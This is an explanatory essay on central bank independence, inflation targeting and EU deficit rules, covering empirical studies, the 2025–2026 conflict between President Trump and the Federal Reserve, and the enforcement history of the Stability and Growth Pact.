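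Inflation targeting poses a similar problem of comparison. Ball and Sheridan (2003), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher. If inflation in every country varied randomly around 4 per cent from one decade to the next, a country with 8 per cent in one decade would probably be closer to 4 in the next, while a country with 4 would probably change little. If the first country adopted a target in between, the target would seem to have reduced inflation by several points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for it, they found no evidence that targets had improved performance.

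Geraats, a Cambridge economist, replied that their tests were too weak to detect a benefit even if targeting had been highly effective. With seven adopters, this is a serious objection. It means the comparison cannot settle whether targets work, but it isn't evidence that they do. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel also report that countries with targets did no better than industrial countries without them, such as Germany and the United States, so a formal target was evidently not the only way to reduce inflation.

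Newer studies follow the same country through time, which removes the effect of anything about it that stays constant. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, used Romelli's index and data from 134 countries between 1972 and 2023. They estimated what happens when a country's score rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Their estimates imply these reductions in annual inflation, in percentage points:

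| Countries | First year | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Developing countries | 3.7 | 10.2 |

The long-run effect is larger because inflation is persistent. In the model used by Athanasopoulos and his co-authors, about 65 per cent of any change in inflation carries over into the next year, so a first-year reduction of 1.3 percentage points eventually becomes 1.3/(1 − 0.65), or about 3.7 points. Most of the reduction happens within ten years. They suggest that when a central bank starts with little credibility, people take longer to believe in a reform.

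The step from 0.25 to 0.75 is much larger than the typical change. The average score in advanced economies rose from 0.48 in the 1970s to 0.77 in 2018–2023. By the same estimate, a rise of that size would reduce inflation by about 2 points a year. That is useful, but far too little to explain the whole decline from the double-digit inflation some of these countries had in the 1970s.

A government that makes its central bank independent may also be fighting inflation in other ways. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tried to deal with this by focusing on the part of each country's central bank independence that they could predict from its earlier score, its neighbours' scores and whether it had recently been in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending programme. The method works only if these predictors affect inflation only through central bank independence. That seems doubtful for IMF programmes,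 which commonly require governments to reduce their deficits as well.

*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, examined how much faster the money supply grew than the economy and how far inflation strayed from its target. Larger reforms reduced excess money growth by about 2 to 3 per cent after ten years, with most of the effect coming from the period before 2000. The effect was significant in democracies but not in autocracies, and it was weak or absent in countries that already had inflation targets. One possible reason is that an inflation target and an independent bank serve much the same purpose, so a country that has one gains little from adding the other.

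The effect also varies a lot between countries. Nagel concludes that independence lowers inflation, though by less than the early studies suggested. But he cites a 2010 study by Klomp and de Haan that found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. As president of an independent central bank, Nagel has an obvious interest in the question, though he reports the unfavourable findings in his speech too.

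### Does independence deserve the credit?

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in 1995 that a common cause might explain the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation. Where people strongly dislike inflation, they will support both an independent central bank and the policies that keep inflation low. Posen thought the financial sector was especially important, because it generally opposes inflation and has the political influence to protect a central bank that fights it. If he is right, a country that makes its central bank legally independent without that support will get little benefit.

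The studies that follow countries through time partly answer Posen, since a lasting national dislike of inflation can't explain why inflation changes after a reform. They can't rule out a change in public opinion that leads to both the reform and lower inflation. Nagel cites work by Agur (2021) showing that in advanced economies reforms tended to come before disinflation, with no sign of the reverse. New Zealand is an exception, since most of its disinflation came before its reform. It also fits poorly with Posen's emphasis on the financial sector. In 1990 that sector was loudly calling New Zealand's target of 0 to 2 per cent a dangerous "obsession", and public support for low inflation was weaker than in Germany.

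McCallum objected to the theory, also in 1995. The government has little reason to enforce Walsh's contract, and delegating to an independent banker has the same weakness because the government can gain by overruling him. McCallum concluded that delegation only moves the time inconsistency problem to whoever can undo the delegation.

Because legislatures act slowly, as Rogoff replied, delegation has some value even if McCallum is right about the government's motives. A government that controls interest rates directly can create a surprise in an afternoon. New Zealand's government would first have to negotiate a new agreement with its central bank or announce an override, and by then people would have adjusted their expectations. This protection depends on the government following its own procedures. Rogoff came close to McCallum's view on this point when he later remarked that "the letter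 of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking", which Eijffinger and de Haan quote in a passage reproduced in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*.

Alan Blinder, who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, doubted that the temptation was real. In his 1998 book *Central Banking in Theory and Practice*, he wrote that the central bankers he knew did not try to push unemployment below the natural rate because they understood that it would lead to inflation. He noted that many countries had brought down high inflation in the 1980s without adopting a rule or a contract. Their central bankers decided to do it and accepted the recessions that followed. In the Barro and Gordon formula, Blinder's view amounts to setting *b*, the weight on surprise inflation, to zero, so discretion produces no inflation bias.

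New Zealand's disinflation before 1990 supports Blinder. But if low inflation depends on central bankers choosing not to inflate, it also depends on who appoints them and whether they can refuse the government's requests. Ioannidou and co-authors, whose work Nagel describes, found that appointments of governors have become more political since 1980 even as the laws have become stronger, and that political appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation. Protecting the bank from politicians would therefore be useful even if Blinder's colleagues never felt the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. The success of independent central banks may then reflect protection from political pressure as much as a solution to time inconsistency. Cross-country data can't separate the two explanations, since both predict higher inflation when the government controls the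 bank.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States in June 2022 and at 10.6 per cent in the euro area that October. Both central banks were independent and aiming for 2 per cent, though the Federal Reserve's target uses a different price index, on which inflation peaked at about 7 per cent. Both were also slow to react. The Federal Reserve first raised its interest rate in March 2022, when consumer price inflation was already about 8 per cent.

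An inflation target doesn't prevent a burst of inflation. A study of 37 advanced economies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), attributes the differences in inflation between countries in 2022 mainly to their reliance on imports from Russia, probably gas, and to how this combined with economic growth after the pandemic. The same study found that over the preceding decades neither independence nor inflation targeting had a significant effect on performance, while the general quality of a country's institutions did. But by then nearly all these countries had fairly independent central banks, so an effect of independence would have been hard to detect. The finding therefore doesn't show that independence could be removed without consequence.

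These price rises also differed from the inflation bias in the Barro and Gordon model, which is steady and fully expected. Few people had predicted them. The unexpected inflation reduced the real value of public debt, which is one of the benefits to governments that Barro and Gordon describe. Central banks nevertheless raised interest rates sharply once they recognised the problem.

Households came to expect higher inflation for the year ahead, but professional forecasters in the euro area still expected only a little over 2 per cent five years ahead. When expectations stay steady, a country can avoid the unemployment that Brazil suffered when it brought inflation down. In the United States, inflation was back to about 3 per cent by the middle of 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. The theory predicts roughly this outcome when people believe a central bank will return inflation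 to its target. But energy prices were also falling and supply chains were recovering, so credibility can't explain the whole fall in inflation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues find separate, tentative evidence that inflation fades faster where central banks are more independent.

The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all kept their 2 per cent targets after missing them by about 5 percentage points or more, whereas New Zealand widened its target range in 1996 after exceeding the top of it by a few tenths of a point. Reputation may explain part of the difference. *Part IV. New Zealand* observes that in the 1990s only countries with a long record of success, such as Germany and Switzerland, seemed able to explain frequent misses without changing their ranges. The timing of the targets also mattered. New Zealand had promised to stay inside a narrow range almost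 continuously, so even a small miss raised the question of whether to dismiss the governor or change the range. A medium-term target can survive a much larger miss because the bank can say that inflation is returning to target, but this also makes it less effective at stopping the bank from acting too late.

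## What happens when a government turns against its central bank?

When the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023, no government seriously tried to stop them. Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has faced an openly hostile president, Donald Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026) reports that he has called for interest rates of 1 per cent or lower. The Fed has kept them above 3.5 per cent. Trump's administration has also tried to dismiss one of the Fed's governors and opened a criminal investigation of its chairman.

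The president appoints the Fed's seven governors to staggered 14-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The governors hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates, and five heads of the Fed's regional banks hold the rest. The president may remove a governor only "for cause", a phrase that the Federal Reserve Act doesn't define, and no president had tried to do so before 2025.

### Cook and Powell

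On 20 August 2025, the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The letter alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Within half an hour Trump demanded her resignation, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. Cook denies wrongdoing, and nobody has charged her with a crime. She sued, and on 9 September, a week before the Fed's next vote on interest rates, a district court ordered that she keep her post while the case continued.

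In January 2026 the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about renovating the Fed's buildings. He called the renovation a pretext for punishing the Fed for its decisions on interest rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, then said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats, so his vote alone could produce a tie and stall Trump's choice of a new chairman.

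The department dropped the investigation in April, according to Financial Express' *Trump sets up committee to investigate Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, and Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell in May. In a reader's letter to the Los Angeles Times (*Letters to the Editor*), Arnaud (2026) credits the senator's threat with ending the investigation. The timing fits, but the department could have dropped a weak case without the threat.

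### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the first, in which the Court held 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The commission enforces competition and consumer law. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone else who uses it. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, so members of dozens of other commissions have probably lost their protection against such dismissal too, and a new AI regulator would face the same difficulty.

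In the second case, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice Roberts cited history to justify treating the Fed differently. He wrote that Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and that Congress realised "it would have to tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a separate bank. The early national banks that followed were also free of presidential control, and Roberts treated the Fed as their successor.

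Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The three dissenters in the first case thought all these agencies should keep their protection, and asked why there should be an exception only for those that influence monetary policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), only one of the four dissenters in Cook's case, Justice Thomas, was prepared to strike down the governors' protection, and even he would have preferred not to decide that question. The other three objected mainly that the Court was settling too much at an early stage of the lawsuit.

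The majority held that protecting the governors is constitutional, and that courts may review a dismissal and keep the governor in office while they do. It also held that the president must explain the evidence to a governor and give them a chance to reply before dismissing them, though a written reply may be enough.

The Court left open what counts as "cause". It rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity is enough, and Cook's view that only a short list of failings, such as neglect of duty, can qualify. It required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. It didn't decide whether a false statement on a mortgage application, made before taking office, would meet that threshold, or whether Cook had made one. The mortgage documents weren't in the court record.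 The Court also didn't decide whether the Constitution entitled her to a hearing, because the Federal Reserve Act already did. In a footnote, the Court added that the order protecting Cook did not forbid the president "from trying again".

Trump tried again to remove Cook. In August the White House wrote to her that he was considering dismissing her, and in October he set up a "committee of inquiry" with three members of his administration. (The Court had mentioned a committee of that name, which President Taft used before dismissing two officials.) One of them is Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, who had often repeated Trump's criticisms of the Fed. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that Cook would have had to hand over her documents immediately but would have seen the White House's only seven days before the hearing.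 Her lawyer also complained that nobody would tell him what standard of "cause" the committee would apply.

On 6 November both sides asked the district court to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). On 17 November Cook refused to attend the hearing, by then planned for December. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the committee has threatened to proceed without her and hold her absence against her. If Trump then dismisses her, the courts will probably have to decide what "cause" means.

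### Did the pressure change interest rates?

Trump says publicly that he wants to influence interest rates, but the clearest evidence suggests that he hasn't succeeded. On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023. KSAT's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous, so Warsh, whom Trump had appointed four months earlier, voted for the increase. Trump later said that Warsh should have voted against it.

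Some earlier decisions look more suspicious. The Fed cut rates three times between September and December 2025, while Trump was trying to remove Cook and inflation was above the 2 per cent target. But it had also cut rates three times in late 2024, before he took office. The Fed attributed the 2025 cuts to a weakening job market, and those cuts left the rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, far above what Trump wanted.

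The Fed then left rates unchanged on 28 October, six days before the midterm elections. Cook and Beth Hammack, head of the Cleveland Fed, voted for a rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). The September rise, only seven weeks before the same elections, is some evidence against the idea that the Fed paused to help the president's party. The Fed also had an economic reason to wait, because the figures showing that inflation had accelerated in October came out only after the meeting. Nobody has produced evidence that the elections affected the decision, but the published record doesn't rule it out, because a member who wanted to wait until after the elections could have given the same economic reasons.

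Cook's vote is some evidence of how a governor responds to intimidation. Roberts had warned that a governor who could lose her job over any alleged misstep would think about that risk when she voted. Until October, Cook had always voted with the majority, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Her first dissent came three weeks after Trump opened the new inquiry, and it was for the higher rates he opposes.

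Warsh's calls with Trump are harder to judge. Trump described one on 3 December, a few days before the Fed's next decision, and said Warsh had praised the economy. Previous presidents and chairmen also talked, though infrequently. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that Warsh's published calendars omit earlier calls, whereas Powell disclosed several meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. The missing entries make it harder for outsiders to check for influence, but they don't show that Warsh gave way. By early December investors expected the Fed to raise rates again on the 9th.

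On the Fed's preferred measure, inflation reached 3.8 per cent in October, or 3.3 per cent without food and energy, and El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018* (2026) notes that it has been above target for more than five years. The war with Iran has pushed up energy prices and the boom in AI investment has added to demand, so political pressure needn't be the reason. But the Fed's rate of 3.75 to 4 per cent is already close to zero after inflation, and Trump's 1 per cent would be nearly 3 points below zero.

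A miss this long raises doubts about whether 2 per cent is still the real target. *Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember* (2026), an article for German investors, reports that Warsh called 2 per cent a hard target in October. He has also stopped announcing where interest rates are likely to go, because he thinks such announcements kept the Fed on the wrong course for too long in 2021 and 2022. Inflation targeting doesn't require these announcements, but without them the public has less evidence of whether the Fed is serious. The strongest evidence that it is serious may be the minutes of the October meeting, in which "almost all" the participants expected further rises. Christopher Waller, whom Trump put on the board in his first term, has been among the strongest advocates of raising rates.

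### Nixon and Erdoğan

President Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election, and White House recordings preserve some of their conversations. The Fed's interest rate did fall, from about 5.6 per cent in August 1971 to 3.3 per cent the following February. Consumer prices rose by 3.4 per cent in 1972, 8.7 per cent in 1973 and 12.3 per cent in 1974.

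Burns was not solely to blame for this. Nixon had imposed price controls in 1971, which held inflation down before the election and let it rebound when they ended, and the price of oil soared in late 1973. Drechsel tried to isolate the effect of the pressure in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and found 160 under Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. Not all contacts involve pressure, so he used what historians know about Nixon and Burns in late 1971 to identify the part that did. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by more than 8 per cent, with no lasting gain in output.

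That is close to what the Barro and Gordon model predicts. But the estimate depends heavily on one episode in which the chairman largely went along with the president, so it would be a mistake to apply the 8 per cent to Trump's campaign while the Fed is raising rates.

In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years. The first, dismissed in July 2019, had kept the interest rate at 24 per cent when Erdoğan wanted it lower. His successor cut it to 8.25 per cent and lost his job in November 2020, after the currency had fallen to a record low. The third, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19 per cent in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. By December the next governor had cut the rate to 14 per cent. Inflation rose from 16 per cent in March 2021 to 36 per cent in December and 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices were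 rising everywhere, but inflation in the euro area peaked at about an eighth of that rate.

### Which protections did the work?

The wording of the law explains little by itself. The Federal Trade Commission's statute lists the permitted grounds for removal (inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance), which looks like firmer protection than the Fed's bare "for cause", yet the commissioners lost and Cook kept her post. The outcomes depended on the courts, and partly on how quickly they acted. The Supreme Court let Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the commission take effect while the lawsuit continued, so she was already out of office when she lost, whereas Cook never missed a vote. Turkey's governors also had fixed terms, but no court reinstated any of them.

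A court can protect only an official who is willing to fight. If Cook had resigned when Trump told her to, Trump could have nominated a successor and the courts would have had nothing to rule on. Burns had the same legal protection in 1971 as Cook has now, but Nixon never had to test it. Powell stayed until the end of his term as chairman despite the threat of prosecution, and the courts may have mattered less in his case than one senator whose vote Trump needed.

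Choosing the chairman gave Trump limited influence because the chairman has only one of twelve votes. If Warsh had opposed the September rise as Trump wished, it would still have passed by 11 votes to 1. One governor's term ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to end can fill only two of the seven seats in four years. Removing Cook would let Trump fill a seat sooner. An analyst at the investment firm Evercore ISI thinks this is the purpose of the renewed inquiry, because Trump seems to believe that a hostile board has constrained Warsh.

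Cases where financial markets protected a central bank are hard to find. The Turkish lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when trading resumed after Ağbal's dismissal, but Erdoğan continued to pursue lower rates. Fear of a similar reaction may have restrained the American administration, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The midterm elections have made a vacancy less useful to Trump, because Republicans lost control of Congress and the new Senate takes office in January 2027. He could still try to dismiss Cook, which would remove a vote for higher rates. But unless the outgoing Senate confirmed a replacement in its last few weeks, he would need a Senate controlled by his opponents to confirm one.

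## What happened to Europe's deficit limits when they began to bind?

A government that borrows heavily can put pressure on a central bank without threatening its staff, because higher interest rates could push the government towards default. The central bank has to consider that risk before raising rates. The countries that planned the euro in the early 1990s had an extra reason to worry about this, because they were about to share one central bank.

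The citizens of a country with its own currency bear most of the cost of its excessive borrowing, through higher interest rates or inflation. If the country shares a currency, the other members bear part of that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve countries of equal size share a currency and each can gain 1 by borrowing more. Each country's borrowing also adds to inflation and does harm of 3, spread evenly across all twelve. The borrower's share of that harm is only 0.25, less than its gain, so it borrows. If all twelve do the same, each gains 1 and suffers 3. They would all be better off with a limit, but each would gain by exceeding it while the others complied.

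The inflation in this example occurs because the central bank gives way. *On the Need for Fiscal Constraints in a Monetary Union* (Chari and Kehoe, 2007) showed that, in its model, deficit limits would only do damage if the central bank could commit to low inflation whatever governments borrowed. Members also feared having to rescue each other. The treaty behind the euro says that no member is liable for another's debts, but lenders could suspect that the others would pay anyway in a crisis, much as people on the flood plain expected a levee. In 2010 the other euro countries did lend Greece the money it needed.

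That treaty, signed at Maastricht in 1992, limits a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) and its total debt to 60 per cent. The two limits are consistent if the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, because a country that runs a 3 per cent deficit every year will then end up with debt of roughly 60 per cent of GDP. If growth is only 3 per cent, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100 per cent.

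In 1997 the member states added the Stability and Growth Pact, which put deadlines on the treaty's excessive deficit procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors budgets and recommends each step. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides. The 1997 timetable allowed ten months from a country's report of its figures to sanctions:

| What the Council decides | Deadline |
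|---|---|
| The country has an excessive deficit and must correct it | 3 months after it reports its figures |
| It has taken no effective action | when its time to act runs out, after 4 months at most |
| It must take specified measures (a "notice") | 1 month later |
| It must pay a deposit or fine, or accept another sanction | 2 months later |

After the initial finding, each step needed two-thirds of the votes, weighted roughly by population, and the country concerned could not vote. The treaty also stopped the Commission and other members from suing a country over its deficit. Lisa Cook could ask a court to enforce the law that protected her, but only finance ministers could enforce the deficit limits, and any of their countries might be the next to exceed one.

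### France and Germany in 2003

Germany had pushed hardest for the pact and was among the first to break it. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Council* (2004, case C-27/04), the Council found in January 2003 that Germany had an excessive deficit and gave it until 21 May to act. Germany took measures that seemed adequate at the time, so the procedure paused. In June the Council made the same finding about France, told it to correct the deficit by 2004, and gave it until 3 October to act.

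On 8 October the Commission recommended a finding that France had taken no effective action. Two weeks later it recommended a notice requiring France to cut its deficit by 1 per cent of GDP in 2004, after adjusting for the business cycle, and to end the excessive deficit by 2005. On 18 November it concluded that Germany's measures had been inadequate after all. It recommended a similar finding and notice for Germany, with a cut of 0.8 per cent of GDP.

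The Commission was therefore willing to give France an extra year, and it later told the Court that it did not dispute the economic case for more time. The disagreement was over whether France and Germany would get that time under a formal notice, which would leave them one step from sanctions.

The Council voted on 25 November. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. None of the Commission's recommendations won the required two-thirds of the votes. Only euro countries voted on the notices, which needed 40 of the 60 votes. Only Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain, with 20 votes between them, backed the Commission.

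The ministers also chose to adopt "conclusions" that welcomed each country's public promise to bring its deficit below 3 per cent by 2005 at the latest. They agreed to hold both procedures "in abeyance for the time being" and said they were ready to issue a notice if either country broke its promise.

The Commission sued, and the Court ruled in July 2004. It refused to annul the failed votes because a vote that falls short of the required majority produces no decision to annul. The missed deadlines made no difference, since the ministers could still adopt the recommendations later. The Court added that the Commission could instead bring an action for failure to act.

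But the Court did annul the conclusions. Under the 1997 regulation, a procedure goes into abeyance only if the country is complying with the Council's recommendation or notice. The Court accepted that a procedure might also stall in practice because nobody could assemble a majority, but the ministers had gone further. They had tied the pause to promises that France and Germany had made for themselves, and these replaced the Council's earlier recommendations as the standard for judging the two countries. They had also put back the deadline without the new Commission recommendation that the treaty required.

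The Council had argued that weaker growth than forecast had made the old deadlines unrealistic, and that the Commission had not offered new ones in the proper form. It also argued that saying nothing after the failed votes would have damaged the pact's credibility and alarmed the markets. These are reasonable points about policy, but they also show how easily the parties to a rule can find good reasons to replace it informally. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the Council had discretion but could not depart from the treaty or from rules it had set for itself.

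The Court left open whether the treaty could oblige ministers to issue a notice to a country that kept ignoring them. The ruling therefore made it harder to change a limit improperly but gave nobody a way to make ministers enforce one. Ministers could still spare a country by voting against a notice, as long as they put no alternative in writing. In December 2004 the Commission accepted 2005 as the deadline for both countries. The Council closed both procedures in 2007 without imposing a sanction.

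### Rewriting the pact

The Council of the EU amended its *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), which sets the procedure's deadlines, in 2005, 2011 and 2024. The 2005 amendments legalized much of what France and Germany had wanted. Until then, a recession normally excused a deficit only if GDP fell by at least 2 per cent in a year, or by somewhat less if the Council agreed. After the change, any fall in GDP could count, and so could a long period of very slow growth. Countries got six months to act instead of four. The Council could also extend the deadline for correcting a deficit if the economy did unexpectedly badly and the Commission recommended an extension.

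There is a reasonable case for these changes, because forcing a country to cut spending while its economy stagnates can make the slump worse. But they came only after the pact had started to constrain its two largest members. When Portugal went through the procedure in 2002, its difficulties did not lead to any change in the rules.

The next changes tightened the rules. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be 12.5 per cent of GDP, not the 3.7 per cent its predecessor had reported. During the debt crisis that followed, the EU made fines harder to block. Under the old procedure, a country escaped a fine if ministers failed to agree on one. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries votes to reject it. A qualified majority is now 55 per cent of the countries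 voting, with 65 per cent of their population.

Reversing the voting rule would help when opinion is divided, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result in 2003. The ministers adopted their conclusions by a two-thirds majority, so the same votes could have rejected the notices under a reversed rule with the same threshold.

The new system faced its first serious test in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits. In 2015 these had been about 5 per cent of GDP in Spain and 4.4 per cent in Portugal. The regulation set the fine at 0.2 per cent of GDP, more than €2 billion for Spain, but allowed the Commission to recommend less if the country gave good reasons. The Commission recommended fining neither country, and the Council did not overturn that recommendation.

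Under the reversed vote, ministers would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the decision not to fine, just as they would have needed one to overturn a fine. The 2011 reform had moved most of the power to be lenient from the ministers to the Commission. The Commission is separate from the governments under the limits, but it works with them every day and needs their cooperation on many other matters. In the same year as the decision not to fine, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France" when a journalist asked why the Commission had given the country leeway on its deficit.

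In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the EU used its general escape clause for the first time. The clause dates from 2011 and lets all member states depart from their budget plans during a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. Nearly every member ran a deficit above 3 per cent that year. The clause did not legally suspend the excessive deficit procedure, but the Commission opened no new procedures until 2024, except against Romania. That procedure began in April 2020 because Romania had already broken the limit in 2019, according to Prompt Media's *Bruxellesul pune pe pauză procedura de deficit excesiv pentru România* (2026).

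Like a war under the gold standard, the pandemic was an easily verified reason to suspend the rules. Ending the suspension was harder because the clause set no end date. The EU had planned to restore the rules in 2023, but extended the suspension to the end of that year because of the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The European Fiscal Board (2026), an independent body that advises the Commission, points out that broad support for households and firms during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 continued long after prices had returned to normal. It adds that most member states have still not fully reversed the spending increases and tax cuts of the pandemic years.

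### Limiting spending instead of the deficit

The rules came back with the treaty's 3 and 60 per cent limits intact, but since 2024 the Council of the EU has also set each country a yearly ceiling on the growth of its "net expenditure". The Council defines this as government spending minus several items, chiefly interest payments, unemployment benefits that rise and fall with the business cycle, spending funded by EU programmes, and one-off measures. It also subtracts the revenue from deliberate tax changes, so a tax cut counts against the ceiling and a tax rise allows more spending.

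If a recession reduces a country's tax receipts by 1 per cent of GDP, its deficit rises but its net expenditure doesn't, so the government has broken no ceiling. If the government raises pensions without raising taxes, net expenditure rises even if a boom keeps the deficit small. The ceiling therefore limits what the government controls. According to the recitals reproduced by EU Monitor, this leaves room for the budget to steady the economy. The measure gives a country some of the benefit of Friedman's 1948 scheme, in which deficits grow automatically in a slump.

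Governments propose these ceilings themselves, in plans that run for four years, or up to seven if they also promise reforms and investment. A country in an excessive deficit procedure must normally improve its underlying budget balance by at least 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. Parltrack's *2023/0137(CNS) Excessive deficit procedure* records a concession made while governments were negotiating the reform. The Commission may take rising interest costs into account when it calculates the required improvement in 2025, 2026 and 2027, the first three years of the new system, when its demands would begin to bind.

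Early results are mixed. In March 2026 the Board reported, in *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans*, preliminary signs that some governments were raising their planned spending when growth was higher than expected and lowering it when growth disappointed, which is nearly the opposite of what the measure is for. The Board also criticised the Commission's "mechanical" way of assessing compliance, which produces labels that are hard to interpret without further explanation.

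### Exceptions for defence and energy

The 2024 rules include a national escape clause, which lets a single country exceed its ceiling when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its finances. In 2025 the Commission invited all members to use it together for extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP. Sixteen countries were using it in November 2025, according to Investor.bg's *ЕК предупреждава за риск от неспазване на фискалната политика в България* (2025), and nineteen a year later, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* (2026).

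Russia's invasion of Ukraine was outside these governments' control, but the extra spending may be permanent. The Commission expects EU defence spending to rise from 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 2.2 per cent in 2028, and no one has announced when it will fall again. An escape clause suits a temporary emergency, after which the old limit makes sense again. If a country needs to spend more permanently, it will eventually have to raise taxes, cut other spending or persuade the others to change the limit. In March 2026 the Board asked governments to start planning for this before the clause expires.

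Three months later the Commission proposed to extend the clause to energy, after a war in the Middle East that began in February 2026 pushed up prices. Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* (2026) describes the flexibility as limited and meant for investment that reduces dependence on fossil fuels. The Board still objected, because it expected governments to use the flexibility well beyond what was strictly necessary, as in 2022 and 2023. It argued that exempting whichever kind of spending is under political pressure encourages the idea that "there are no trade-offs in fiscal policy". It recommended that any help be temporary, go only to vulnerable households and firms, and be paid for by cuts or revenue elsewhere.

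The Board's argument resembles Obstfeld's point about exchange rates, that an exception can weaken a limit just because people expect it to be used more. If governments think the next emergency will also bring an exemption, they have less reason to keep some borrowing in reserve. But refusing all flexibility might have led several governments to breach their ceilings openly, which could have damaged the new rules more. The Board can only advise, and the Commission went ahead.

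### Ten countries in the procedure

By November 2026, ten of the EU's 27 members were in an excessive deficit procedure. *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (EUbusiness, 2026) summarises the assessment the Commission published on 24 November. The procedure is in abeyance for Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The European Commission (2025) explained that this means no further steps follow for the time being, but the procedure stays open and the country remains bound by the Council's recommendation. Ministers also used the word "abeyance" in 2003, but they had replaced the recommendation with the countries' own promises. Germany's earlier pause, in May 2003 before the dispute began, was lawful, like the current ones.

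A lawful abeyance can still be generous. Romania is in abeyance although the Commission expects its deficit to be 6 per cent of GDP in 2026, twice the limit, and still 5.6 per cent in 2028. Romania has until 2030 to correct it, ten years after the procedure began. The deficit is falling, from 7.8 per cent in 2025. But the economy is shrinking slightly, and faster cuts could deepen the recession. The rules now routinely allow what ministers had to improvise for France in 2003, which was more time in exchange for a credible effort.

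The 3 per cent limit has also become less definite. Italy may leave the procedure in spring 2027 because the Commission expects its deficit to stay below 3 per cent after allowing for the flexibility on defence and energy. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reports that the Commission also examined Germany and Lithuania and found that neither warranted a procedure at this stage.

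The European Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. In the summer, its *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026) had counted Hungary among the countries that had taken effective action, even though Hungary's deficit was already heading for about 7 per cent of GDP. According to Agence Europe, the Commission thought it better to wait until the autumn because a new government had inherited the problem and would revise its budget plans. By November the deficit forecast was 7.3 per cent.

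Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, and the Council opened a procedure against it on 10 July. According to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026), the Commission based its finding on a forecast that Bulgaria's net expenditure would grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026. The Council had allowed 4.2 per cent, and the difference is worth 2.3 per cent of GDP.

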